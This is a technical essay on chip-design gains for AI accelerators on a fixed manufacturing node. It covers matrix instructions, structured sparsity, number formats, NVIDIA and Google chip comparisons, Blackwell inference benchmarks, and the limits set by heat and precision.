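Before a processor can do arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and read the numbers involved. Dally estimates that these steps use about 30 picojoules per instruction, again on a 45-nanometre process. A 16-bit multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a total, uses 1.5 picojoules. A processor that issues one instruction for each multiply-add therefore uses 95% of this energy on overhead.

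NVIDIA's solution was to make each instruction do more:

| Instruction | Energy for arithmetic | Energy for overhead | Overhead as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 95% |
| Four-element dot product | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 21% |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 30 pJ | 16% |

(Dally's own percentages are 2,000, 500, 22 and 16. The first two compare the overhead with the arithmetic, but the others seem to be shares of the total, so the table uses shares throughout.)

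The 16-bit matrix instruction spends as much energy on arithmetic as about 73 single multiply-adds. If it performs that many, the total energy per multiply-add falls from 31.5 picojoules to 1.9. A 1,000-watt chip could then go from 32 trillion multiply-adds per second to about 520 trillion, if it had room for the multipliers. It would also need less area for control, because one set of fetching and decoding circuits would serve many multipliers. The first TPU took this further, with instructions that could keep a unit busy for thousands of clock cycles.

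Most of this gain has already been achieved. Removing all the remaining overhead from the 16-bit matrix instruction would allow only 27% more arithmetic for the same energy, and doing so for the 8-bit instruction would allow 19% more. The main drawback of matrix instructions is that they help only with matrix multiplication, so the chip needs other units for steps such as applying a function to each number separately.

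### Structured sparsity

Many of the weights in a neural network (the numbers it learns in training) contribute little, so they can be set to zero and the multiplications that use them skipped. But if the zeros could be anywhere, the hardware would have trouble finding the remaining numbers quickly. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) describes NVIDIA's compromise, the 2:4 pattern, in which at least two weights in every group of four consecutive weights must be zero.

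The chip stores two weights from each group of four, each with a 2-bit index giving its position in the group. When it multiplies the weights by another matrix, it uses the indices to pick out the matching numbers and skips the rest. Each group then takes two multiplications instead of four, so the same multipliers can finish in half the time. The chip needs extra circuits to do the selection, and it has to feed in the other matrix twice as fast.

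Sparsity doubles the peak rate on a data sheet. NVIDIA lists the A100, its main AI chip of 2020, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity and 624 trillion with it. The H100-equivalent is based on the H100's rate without sparsity, about 990 trillion.

In practice, many users get nothing from this doubling, partly because pruning (setting weights to zero) can reduce accuracy. *SlideSparse* (2026) compared Qwen3 language models with and without pruning. Reasoning accuracy fell from 54% to 15% with the 2:4 pattern, but stayed roughly the same with a milder pattern that removes a quarter of the weights. Current chips don't directly support the milder pattern. *SlideSparse* works around this by splitting each group of eight weights into three overlapping groups that fit the 2:4 rule. This takes six multiplications instead of eight, so the speedup can't exceed 1.33 times.

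The speedup from 2:4 sparsity is also unreliable. *SpenseGPT* (2026) measured speedups of up to 2x for large matrices on NVIDIA's B200, but the sparse version was sometimes slower than the ordinary one for small matrices. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) found a median speedup of only 1.06x on AMD's MI300A.

Narrower numbers are an alternative to sparsity, and in theory they give the same doubling. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, compared the two on language models with 8 billion parameters. On an H100, 16-bit arithmetic with 2:4 sparsity ran at 74% of the speed of ordinary 8-bit arithmetic and introduced 5 to 16 times as much error across the models' operations. It also needed more memory, because a sparse 16-bit matrix takes up 9 bits per original number once its indices are included, compared with 8 for an ordinary 8-bit matrix.

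The case for sparsity is stronger once a chip has reached its narrowest number format. When Qin added 2:4 sparsity to 8-bit arithmetic, the linear layers ran 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. A retrained sparse model on an H100 processed prompts 27% faster than the ordinary 8-bit model and did about as well on a test of school mathematics. But developers have to pay for the retraining, and few have. In 2026 the maintainers of vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source tools for running and compressing language models, removed support for 2:4 sparsity because so few people used it.

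A fixed sparsity pattern like 2:4 can double peak throughput only once. Removing more weights could raise it again, and Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, suggests keeping only 25% or 10% of them. But Dally warns that energy savings from sparsity are "surprisingly difficult" to get, because the overhead of irregular work can easily exceed the savings in arithmetic. Since language models already struggle when they lose half their weights, sparser patterns don't look like a dependable source of further gains.

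### Removing circuits that AI doesn't use

GPUs were originally graphics chips, and many also serve scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic for simulations. AI needs little graphics hardware or 64-bit arithmetic. A 64-bit floating-point number has a 53-bit significand, so a multiplier for such numbers has to combine about 2,800 pairs of bits. By the square rule, it takes up as much room as 23 FP16 multipliers.

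If removing such circuits freed 5% of the die in the area-budget example, the matrix units could grow from 30% to 35% of the die, and peak performance would rise by 17%. The company would lose customers who want one chip for both AI and simulation. It also couldn't repeat the gain, because the circuits can be removed only once. Even if matrix units covered the whole die, peak performance would be only 3.3 times its original level, and the chip would have no memory or connections.

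Designers can also free area by shrinking large, complex processor cores. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018) describes Pollack's rule, an observation that a processor's performance grows roughly with the square root of its area. By this rule, halving a general-purpose core's area reduces its performance by only about 29%. Matrix units consist of many copies of the same small circuit, so their peak performance grows in proportion to their area. Moving area from cores to matrix units is therefore attractive for a chip that spends most of its time on matrix multiplication.

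*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates how far specialisation could go. It models Galileo, a chip without 64-bit arithmetic or the large register files (small, fast memories beside the arithmetic units) that GPUs need. One version matches the A100's peak 16-bit performance with 1.7 times less area, but it runs at 2.4 GHz and the A100 at 1.4 GHz, which accounts for the whole difference in area. Specialisation let Galileo fit about as many multipliers per square millimetre as the A100, despite using an older process with much larger transistors. The modelled chip also has two stacks of memory where the A100 has five, so it needs less area for memory connections.

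### Reusing data inside the chip

Moving a number often takes more energy than multiplying it. By Dally's figures, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading a 32-bit word from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits takes about 5 picojoules, from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip about 50, and from a separate memory chip about 640. Designers can therefore save a lot of energy by reading each number once and using it many times.

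The TPU does this with a systolic array, a grid of cells that pass numbers to their neighbours. Chao and Saeta (2019), in *Cloud TPU*, illustrate it with a grid of three rows and three columns:

1. The chip loads one weight into each cell, where it stays.
2. The inputs enter along one edge, with each row's input delayed by one clock cycle more than the last.
3. Each cell multiplies its input by its weight and adds the product to a partial sum from the neighbouring cell.
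4. In the next cycle, the cell passes the input on in one direction and the new sum in the other. Finished sums leave at the far edge.

If three sets of three inputs pass through the grid, the chip performs 27 multiplications. It reads nine weights and nine inputs from memory, 18 numbers in all. Without reuse, it would read two numbers for each multiplication, or 54 in total.

Larger grids save more energy per multiplication, but the added savings shrink quickly. The first TPU had a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns, so it could perform 65,536 multiply-adds per cycle while reading only 256 values from its buffer. In a grid with 128 rows and columns, each number read is used in 128 multiplications, so a 50-picojoule read adds about 0.4 picojoules to each. Doubling the grid's sides would save at most another 0.2 picojoules per multiplication.

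A large grid can also waste multipliers. A model layer with only 128 by 128 weights fills a quarter of a 256-by-256 grid, and the other cells do nothing useful. Google's second and third TPU generations used 128-by-128 grids.

Where reuse within the grid isn't enough, designers can add memory to the chip, but this leaves less area for arithmetic. The first TPU's main buffer held 24 megabytes and occupied almost a third of the die, more than the matrix unit. Even so, external memory speed limited four of the six applications on which Jouppi and colleagues tested the chip. They estimated that the faster memory of a GPU of the time would have tripled the chip's achieved performance without changing its peak.

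Designers can also change the dataflow, the order in which a chip loads, keeps and replaces numbers. Dally reports that in one NVIDIA study of designs for an image-recognition network, dataflows that reused data at several levels of memory improved energy efficiency by 43%. Such gains can recur to some extent, because a new type of model may offer different chances for reuse. But a new chip takes years to develop, and a design that suits one model too closely may perform badly on the next.

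### Layout, circuits and voltage

A designer can make circuits smaller, faster or more efficient without changing the architecture. Voltage has the largest effect. A circuit's switching energy is roughly proportional to the square of its voltage, so lowering the voltage saves energy but also slows the circuit.

An experimental NVIDIA chip made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process shows how large this trade-off is. According to Dally, it measures 0.153 square millimetres, performs 1,024 4-bit multiply-adds per cycle and runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts. Its clock speed is 152 MHz at the lowest voltage and 1,760 MHz at the highest. Counting a multiply-add as two operations, the chip performs about 2 trillion operations per second per square millimetre at the lowest speed and 24 trillion at the highest. By the square rule, each operation takes about five times as much energy at the highest voltage. With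 nearly 12 times as many operations per second, the chip therefore draws roughly 60 times as much power.

A company short of wafers would therefore prefer a high voltage, while one short of electricity would prefer a low one. Large accelerators already produce a lot of heat, so they can't simply run at the top of the voltage range. Saving energy elsewhere on the chip leaves more power for a faster clock. Processors commonly save energy through clock gating, which stops the clock to idle blocks, and power gating, which cuts their power.

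Better circuits can also reduce the energy used to move data. Dally notes that most of the energy in a memory access goes into communication, and describes on-chip wires that use about a quarter of the usual energy because their voltage changes less with each signal. These wires need more sensitive receivers, which add area and design work.

Layout affects area and speed. Placing connected circuits closer together shortens the wires, so signals arrive sooner. The slowest path through a circuit limits its clock, so even a small change to that path can speed up the whole block. For example, the simplified multiplier in *The AetherFloat Family* is smaller and has a 12% shorter delay. It could run about 13% faster if nothing else limited the clock.

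The manufacturer can help by tuning the process and the standard cells together, as TSMC did for the 6% shrink of N4 and the 9% area saving of N3X. These gains are small but repeatable, although designers must redraw the chip each time. Three successive 6% shrinks, for instance, would fit 20% more circuits into the same area.

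## How much have designers gained on an unchanged node?

NVIDIA's GPUs offer a long public record of how much design can add. In a 2023 talk, Dally showed that NVIDIA's fastest chip for inference went from 3.94 trillion operations per second in 2012 (the K20X) to 4,000 trillion in 2022 (the H100). He split this thousandfold gain into four factors. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the record to the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion, and added a factor for die area.

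| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Structured sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Larger die area | not counted | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

The process contributes little in either version. *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's post on NVIDIA's blog, contrasts this with earlier decades, when engineers could rely on ever smaller and faster transistors. In the 2023 version, taken at face value, design accounts for a 400-fold gain (16 × 12.5 × 2).

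This is a company's account of its own engineering, and it counts the K20X's 32-bit operations, the H100's 8-bit operations and the B200's 4-bit operations as equal. The figures for the two newer chips also assume 2:4 sparsity, which few users have adopted. Without sparsity, and with each operation weighted by its number of bits, the H100 has about 125 times the K20X's performance, not 1,000 times.

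Smaller transistors also made room for many of the design changes. The K20X's die has 7.1 billion transistors on 552 mm², while the H100's has 80 billion on 814 mm², so each square millimetre holds 7.6 times as many. At the K20X's density, a die as large as the H100's would hold only about 10 billion transistors. If NVIDIA had scaled the H100's design down to fit that number and kept its clock speed, the chip would deliver about 90 times the performance of a K20X of equal area, or 45 times without sparsity. Even these figures overstate the gain from design, because the H100's clock reaches 1.98 GHz, partly thanks to newer transistors, while those of the K40 and M40, two of NVIDIA's 28-nanometre chips, reach about 0.9 and 1.1 GHz.

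Dally's two versions also imply that new architecture contributed little to the latest gain, from the H100 to the B200. The product of the factors grows 4.8-fold. Narrower numbers account for a factor of 2, die area for another 2 and the process for 1.2, while the factors for instructions and sparsity don't change.

### Comparing chips from the same node family

Comparing two chips from the same node family shows the effect of design more clearly, because their transistors are nearly the same size. The table compares five such pairs. Performance is the peak rate without sparsity, and power is the manufacturer's rated limit.

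| Chips | Process | Number format | Peak, trillion operations per second | Gain per chip | Gain per mm² | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K40 → M40 | 28 nm | 32-bit | 4.29 → 6.8 | 1.6× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| P100 → V100, ordinary cores | 16 → 12 nm | 32-bit | 10.6 → 15.7 | 1.5× | 1.1× | 1.5× |
| P100 → V100, with matrix units | 16 → 12 nm | 16-bit | 21.2 → 125 | 5.9× | 4.4× | 5.9× |
| TPU v2 → TPU v3 | 16 nm | 16-bit | 46 → 123 | 2.7× | 2.5× | 1.7× |
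| H100 → B200 | 4N → 4NP | 16-bit | 990 → 2,250 | 2.3× | about 1.15× | 1.6× |
| B200 → B300 | 4NP | 8-bit | 5,000 → 5,000 | 1.0× | 1.0× | 0.9× |
| B200 → B300 | 4NP | 4-bit | 10,000 → 15,000 | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.3× |

(NVIDIA hasn't published the exact die area of the B200 or B300. The last two rows use the faster version of the B200 that NVIDIA sells in its GB200 systems.)

NVIDIA's K40 and M40 show what a company can gain by giving up circuits that AI doesn't need. The K40 does 64-bit arithmetic at a third of its 32-bit rate, and the M40 at only 1/32 (Smith, 2017, *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled*). From the K40 to the M40, NVIDIA cut 64-bit performance by 85% and raised 32-bit performance per square millimetre by almost half.

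The largest gain in the table is from the P100 to the V100. Transistor density explains almost none of it. Although TSMC calls their processes "16-nanometre" and "12-nanometre", the V100 has only 3% more transistors per square millimetre. The main change was that NVIDIA added matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores. Smith explains that they let each of the chip's streaming multiprocessors perform 1,024 operations per clock cycle, four times as many as its ordinary cores perform with 16-bit numbers. The V100 also has 80 active multiprocessors, compared with the P100's 56. Multiplying the two ratios gives 5.7, nearly the whole gain per chip. Without the matrix units, performance per square millimetre rose by only about 11%.

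NVIDIA advertised an even larger gain. OLCF's *Volta Architecture* (2018), a set of workshop slides from an American supercomputing centre, lists it as twelvefold for training. About half of that comes from the change of number format, because the figure compares the V100's 16-bit matrix units with the P100's 32-bit arithmetic.

The gain was much smaller in use. PC Gamer's *Nvidia reveals Volta GV100 GPU and the Tesla V100* reports NVIDIA's own results for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. The V100 trained it 2.4 times as fast as the P100 and ran the trained network 3.7 times as fast. Per square millimetre of chip, the speedups were 1.8 and 2.8 times. Memory bandwidth probably limited the V100's gains, since it was only 1.25 times the P100's.

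Google made its second and third TPU generations on the same 16-nanometre process. The TPU v3 has twice as many matrix units as the TPU v2 and a clock about a third faster, yet its die is only 6% larger. Google's engineers had learned from the TPU v2 which blocks were hard to arrange, so they could pack the next chip more tightly. But the faster chip needs more power, and Google had to cool it with liquid. Its rated limit is 450 watts, against 280 for the TPU v2. Ratings are only a rough guide to actual use, since Google Cloud gives a measured average of 220 watts for the TPU v3.

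The TPU v3 also kept more of its gain in practice than the V100 did. It ran both standard training benchmarks and a set of Google's production models 1.8 times as fast on average as the TPU v2, or about 1.7 times as fast per square millimetre. Memory bandwidth was only 1.35 times as high, so the extra matrix units were useful even though memory hadn't kept up.

NVIDIA and Google both made these large gains early in a design's life. NVIDIA was adding matrix units to its GPUs for the first time, a step it can't repeat, and Google was improving on the TPU v2, its first training chip, whose layout had plenty of room for improvement. Blackwell is a better guide to how much a mature design can still improve.

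### From H100 to B200

NVIDIA usually moves to a finer node with each generation, but it made Blackwell on 4NP, a slightly improved version of the H100's 4N process. Smith (2024) concluded in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* that nearly all of Blackwell's efficiency gain had to come from the architecture.

The B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the H100 performs 990 trillion, which makes the B200 2.27 times as fast. But it consists of two dies that NVIDIA describes as "reticle-sized". If each measures 800 mm², the accelerator has 1,600 mm² of logic silicon, 1.97 times the H100's 814 mm². The gain per unit of area is therefore

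*2.27 / 1.97 ≈ 1.15*

If each die were 858 mm², the reticle limit, the gain would be only 1.08×. The faster version in the GB200 performs 2,500 trillion operations per second, a gain of 1.2× to 1.28×. This explains the slightly higher figure of 1.25× from Dean and from Tom's Hardware, which compares the chips die for die. All these figures include any gain from TSMC's process improvements.

Performance per watt improved more than performance per square millimetre. The B200's power limit is 1,000 watts and the H100's is 700, so performance per watt rose to 1.6 times the H100's. NVIDIA also announced the B100, a slower version of the same chip with a 700-watt limit. It offers 1.8 times the H100's performance at the same power, but about 8% less performance per square millimetre. It would therefore increase the computing a data centre could do with limited electricity, but not theамount a factory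 could produce from limited wafers.

Each Blackwell die has 30% more transistors than the H100's die but performs only 14% more 16-bit operations per second. Some of the transistors went into new features. Blackwell's matrix units can handle 4-bit and 6-bit numbers, and each multiprocessor has a new 256-kilobyte memory for intermediate results. The link between the two dies also takes up space. NVIDIA saved some area elsewhere by giving each die two fewer memory interfaces than the H100's die has. It also cut the matrix units' 64-bit performance from 67 trillion operations per second to 40 trillion for the whole accelerator.

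The 4-bit format gives a much larger gain to anyone who can use it. The B200 performs 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 4.5 times as many as the H100 does in its narrowest format, 8 bits. Per square millimetre, the gain is about 2.3 times, and a factor of 2 comes from the switch from 8 bits to 4.

### From B200 to B300

The B300, which NVIDIA also calls Blackwell Ultra, is an even closer match to its predecessor, the B200. NVIDIA lists the same 4NP process and 208 billion transistors for both. Peak 8-bit performance didn't change, but peak 4-bit performance rose by half. NVIDIA also doubled the rate at which the chip computes exponentials, which language models need for attention, the step that weighs how relevant earlier tokens are to the next one. Maximum power rose from 1,200 to 1,400 watts, so the B300's rated 8-bit performance per watt is lower than the B200's.

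Chip statistics can make an improvement in one number format look like general progress. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on a GB300 buys 32% more peak performance than one spent on a GB200, weighting each operation by its number of bits. Since 8-bit performance is the same, the increase must come from the 4-bit rating.

Measured gains don't follow the data sheet closely. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, found that the B300 generated tokens up to 1.5 times as fast as the B200 in 8-bit tests but only up to 1.1 times as fast in 4-bit tests, the reverse of what the ratings suggest. They thought the new chip's software might still be immature. In tests by the LMSYS team, reported by Wccftech, the B300 reached 1.53 times the B200's peak throughput on a DeepSeek model with long prompts, with both chips in racks of 72. Some of these gains may come from the B300's memory,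 which has 50% more capacity, so one chip can hold more users' conversations at once.

### How much faster Blackwell serves large models

Based on peak ratings, a Blackwell accelerator should be two to three times as fast as a Hopper one at the same precision. In March 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the real difference was around 20 times when the large language models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 ran at 100 tokens per second. He argued that most of the gap comes from how fast data moves, and that number formats with fewer bits explain little of it because these models run in 8 bits. By his figures, data moves at tens of terabytes per second or more within a chip, about 1 terabyte per second between chips in a rack, and about 0.1 terabytes per second between racks.

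SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that can test the claim. It measures how many tokens per second a system processes per chip in use at a set speed for each user. The speed matters because a chip can process many requests in a batch, and a larger batch raises total output but makes each user wait longer for the next token. Systems that perform similarly at low speeds can therefore differ greatly at high ones.

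The results for DeepSeek R1, a model with about 670 billion parameters, broadly support Patel. SemiAnalysis used 8-bit arithmetic, prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. At 100 tokens per second for each user, a GB200 rack processed 4,728 tokens per second per chip, 32 times as many as the 149 that H100s processed. At 54 tokens per second for each user, the ratio was 11. The GB200 costs more and uses more power, so its advantage at 100 tokens per second falls to 23 times per megawatt and 20 times per dollar, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*.

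Tests of two systems between these extremes help separate the causes. The H200 has the same logic chip as the H100 but better memory. The B200 has Blackwell chips but comes in ordinary servers of eight, while the GB200 system connects 72 of them in one rack. The table gives tokens per second per chip, with the gain over the row above in brackets.

| System | Main change from the row above | 71 tokens per second per user | 94–100 tokens per second per user |
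|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | | 281 | 154 |
| H200 | More and faster memory | 974 (3.5×) | 779 (5.1×) |
| B200 | Blackwell chip with two dies | 2,846 (2.9×) | 1,429 (1.8×) |
| GB200 | Fast links between 72 chips | about 5,900 (2.1×) | 4,728 (3.3×) |

The figures for the first three systems come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100* and two similar comparisons, one of the H100 and H200 and one of the H200 and GB300. The GB200's value at 71 tokens per second is interpolated from its results at 54 and 77. The speeds in the last column differ slightly, which affects the ratios a little.

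### What memory contributes

The largest factor in the last column comes from memory alone. Verda, a cloud provider, lists identical arithmetic performance for the H100 and H200 in every format. The H200 has 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth, yet it processed 5.1 times as many tokens.

DeepSeek R1's size probably explains why the effect is so large. In 8-bit form, its parameters take up about 670 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, so the model doesn't fit in one server and has to be split across servers, which are linked by slower connections. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the model and for many users' conversations. A smaller model that fitted comfortably on the H100s would gain much less from the change, so Patel's figure of 20 doesn't apply to AI models in general.

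### What the Blackwell chip contributes

When memory is more nearly equal, the Blackwell B200 has a modest advantage over the H200. At about 97 tokens per second, the B200 processed 1.8 times as many tokens but used almost twice as much logic silicon, so its output per square millimetre was about 7% lower. Producing tokens quickly depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the B200 has only 1.67 times the H200's. At 45 and 71 tokens per second, where larger batches make better use of the arithmetic units, the B200 processed 2.9 times as many tokens, or about 1.5 times as many per square millimetre.

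That is more than the 1.15 times expected from peak 16-bit performance, so other changes must have helped. The B200's links to neighbouring chips are twice as fast, for example, and its new on-chip memory reduces traffic to the HBM. The B200's efficiency advantage shrinks as speed rises. In another SemiAnalysis comparison, it processed 2.4 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 at the lowest of three speeds but only 1.35 times as many at the highest.

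### What the rack contributes

The GB200 chip differs little from the B200, with peak performance about 11% higher. The main difference is that NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, links 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack, compared with eight in a B200 server. Patel and colleagues put NVLink's speed at 900 gigabytes per second per GPU in each direction, compared with 50 to 100 for the networks that usually connect servers.

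This matters for DeepSeek R1 because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. But the tokens in a large batch together use nearly all the experts, so the chips must read almost all the model's parameters from memory at each step.

If eight chips share one copy of the model, each must read about 84 gigabytes per step. At the B200's bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, this takes more than 10 milliseconds, so the system can complete at most about 95 steps per second. If 32 chips share the copy, each reads 21 gigabytes, which takes less than 3 milliseconds. However, the chips must send every token to the chips that hold the experts it needs, and slow links would cancel much of the benefit. The eight-chip server can still exceed 95 tokens per second for each user with software that predicts several tokens per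 step, or with small batches, which need fewer experts but reduce the server's total output.

The rack's advantage therefore depends on how fast users want responses. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compared the two systems using 4-bit arithmetic. At 125 tokens per second per user, the GB200 processed 4.4 times as many tokens per chip as the B200. At 25 tokens per second, it processed only about 15% more, and at 250 the B200 was slightly ahead. When responses are very fast, batches are so small that eight chips can handle them, and the other connections in the rack go mostly unused.

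The GB200 has about twice the H100's logic silicon, so a 32-fold gain over the H100 is about 16-fold per square millimetre, and an 11-fold gain is about 6-fold. These per-area figures are slightly too high because they leave out the rack's separate NVLink switch chips, which also use wafers. The GB200 also has 2.4 times as much HBM as the H100, which contributes to the gain.

The H200 is probably a fairer comparison, since it removes most of the penalty for a model that doesn't fit in memory. The GB300, the newest Blackwell system, processed 6.6 times as many tokens per chip as the H200 at 57 tokens per second and 7.3 times as many at 94. The ratio is eight in Li's index, which is calculated from specifications. The measured advantage per square millimetre of silicon is roughly 3.5 times, and much of it comes from the rack.

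### How much software changes the results

Software improvements can widen the gap between two chips after both are on sale. Patel and colleagues found that B200s running SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, doubled their output at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. The H200, running NVIDIA's own software, didn't improve over the same four months because it was already performing close to its limits. NVIDIA claims that software had raised the GB200's output up to fivefold in four months for work that needs quick responses.

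These changes make it hard to assign exact shares of the gain to memory, silicon and networking. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, H200s with a different software setup processed 249 tokens per second per chip at 100 tokens per second per user, a third of the 779 in the table. If that figure replaced the 779, the gain from memory would fall from 5.1 times to 1.6, and that from the Blackwell chip would rise from 1.8 times to 5.7. SemiAnalysis also warns that some of its figures aren't directly comparable when one system uses separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers.

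The total gap varies too. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues reported that the GB200 was up to 55 times as fast as the H100 at 75 tokens per second per user. At 116 tokens per second per user, it was up to 98 times as fast when it used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit. In the later 8-bit results from SemiAnalysis, the ratio was about 25 at 77 tokens per second per user. Both comparisons used the same chips, so the difference must come from software or test settings.

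## What physical limits hold the gain down?

Narrower number formats and matrix units produced most of the design gains so far, and faster memory and networking turned much of Blackwell's peak performance into useful work. Each of these approaches has a limit on a fixed node. Few bits can still be cut from number formats, and denser arithmetic produces more heat. Memory often can't supply data fast enough to keep more multipliers busy, and later rounds of specialisation tend to add less than the first.

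### Number formats are running out of bits

The width of today's 4-bit numbers can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit. If each halving doubled throughput, the remaining gain would be fourfold. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a matrix unit must keep its running totals in many bits even when its inputs have few.

Training can't yet use numbers as short as four bits in every layer. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit training with bfloat16 on two NVIDIA models, using up to a trillion tokens. One model had 8 billion parameters. The other was a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. With the paper's best method, and with the last 15% of layers kept in bfloat16, the final loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was almost 1.2% higher than with bfloat16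 alone for the smaller model and 0.81% higher for the larger one. When every layer of the smaller model used 4-bit numbers, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

Short experiments can miss this kind of failure. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of different 4-bit methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion training tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a new technique that cut the loss gap from 0.94% to 0.59%, but the model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on only 60 billion tokens, so results like this call for caution.

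Making up a 1% difference in loss could plausibly take about 20% more training compute for a large language model. By the earlier estimate, 4-bit training computes the linear layers 2.7 times as fast as bfloat16, so it would still be well ahead. But it is only about 35% faster than 8-bit training, and a 1% gap in loss would cancel more than half of that advantage. The gap between 4-bit and 8-bit training is probably smaller than 1%, since 8-bit training has some error of its own.

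### Can larger models make up for low precision?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers have extended them to low precision by treating a model with fewer bits as if it had fewer parameters. In one version, a model with *N* parameters at *P* bits performs like a full-precision model with

*N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³*

parameters, where *γ* is a constant that researchers fit to experiments. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar curve for models with very few bits per weight. With *γ* = 2, a value chosen only for illustration, the effective size is 95% of the real size at 8 bits, 65% at 4 bits, 25% at 2 bits and 6% at 1 bit. If halving the bits lets a chip train twice as many parameters in the same time, it pays only while the effective size per parameter falls by less than half. In this example, going from 8 bits to 4 is worthwhile and going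 from 4 to 2 is not.

Under such a law, developers can always compensate for low precision with a bigger model, but Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, think that part of the error persists. In their example, a model has one weight, whose best value is 1/4, and runs on a chip that can only use whole numbers. The training program keeps a precise copy of the weight, rounds it for each calculation and then adjusts the precise copy. It pushes the copy up when the rounded weight is 0 and down three times as hard when it is 1, so the rounded weight is 0 for three quarters of the time and 1 for the rest. If the loss is the squared distance from 1/4, it averages 3/16, three times what a steady 0 would give, and further training doesn't reduce it.

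Kim and colleagues trained models with up to 910 million parameters on up to 35.8 billion tokens. Adding a persistent error to the scaling law made its predictions considerably more accurate. In one test of a model with 430 million parameters, the best 4-bit method raised the loss by about 1.1%, from 3.245 in bfloat16 to 3.280. Most of the added loss came from the forward pass, in which the model computes its output. Using 4 bits only in that pass raised the loss by at least 0.94%, while using them only in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, raised it by as little as 0.32%.

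Their law implies that the best precision rises with the compute budget, because the persistent error stays the same while other errors shrink. The largest training runs would then gain least from 4-bit arithmetic. But this is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the theory is unsettled. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyses a simplified form of training with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that errors tend to average out. There, low precision need not leave a persistent error if the model's width and training time grow.

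Developers can also change precision during training. In NVIDIA's tests for *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, switching to bfloat16 near the end reduced the gap in loss while leaving most of the arithmetic in four bits. Four-bit training therefore looks useful at large scale, but there is little evidence that two-bit training would be.

Running a finished model below four bits also lowers its quality. The start-up Taalas built Llama 3.1 8B directly into a chip, using 3-bit and 6-bit parameters. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) estimated indirectly, from the chip's public service, that its text predictions were 14.6% worse than the 16-bit model's, or about as good as those of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They work for Exstill, a competing start-up.

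### Denser arithmetic produces more heat

Each halving of the bits has also saved energy. Without that saving, a chip that does more arithmetic per square millimetre produces more heat per square millimetre. Muralidhar, Borovica-Gajic and Buyya (2022), in *Energy Efficient Computing Systems*, give the standard equation for the power that circuits use when they switch:

*P = A × C × V² × f*

Here *A* is the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it must move), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. Leakage adds to this switching power and accounts for 20 to 40% of a microprocessor's total power. A finer node lowers the capacitance of each transistor. On a fixed node, designers who want to cut switching power have to switch fewer transistors, shorten the wires, or lower the voltage or clock speed.

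Chipmakers used to keep power per square millimetre constant by lowering the voltage with each new node. A node that shrank every dimension to 0.7 of its old value fit twice as many logic gates in the same area, while the energy per switch fell to about a third and the clock ran 1.4 times as fast. Voltage reductions essentially stopped in the mid-2000s, according to *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016). Since then, the same shrink has reduced the energy per switch to 0.7 of its old value at best, so twice as many gates use at least 1.4 times as much power even at the old clock speed.

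A chip can have more transistors than it can run at once without overheating, a problem engineers call dark silicon. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) modelled an 800 mm² chip on a 5-nanometre process at 1 GHz and found that an 800-watt limit cut its potential throughput by about 70%.

Phone makers fill dark silicon with specialised circuits, called accelerators, that mostly stay off. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (Dangi, Bandara and colleagues, 2024) reports that Apple's phone chips went from fewer than 10 accelerators in 2010 to more than 40 in 2018. This approach makes sense when silicon is cheap and power is scarce, but a company that is short of wafers would rather use the whole die and run it more slowly.

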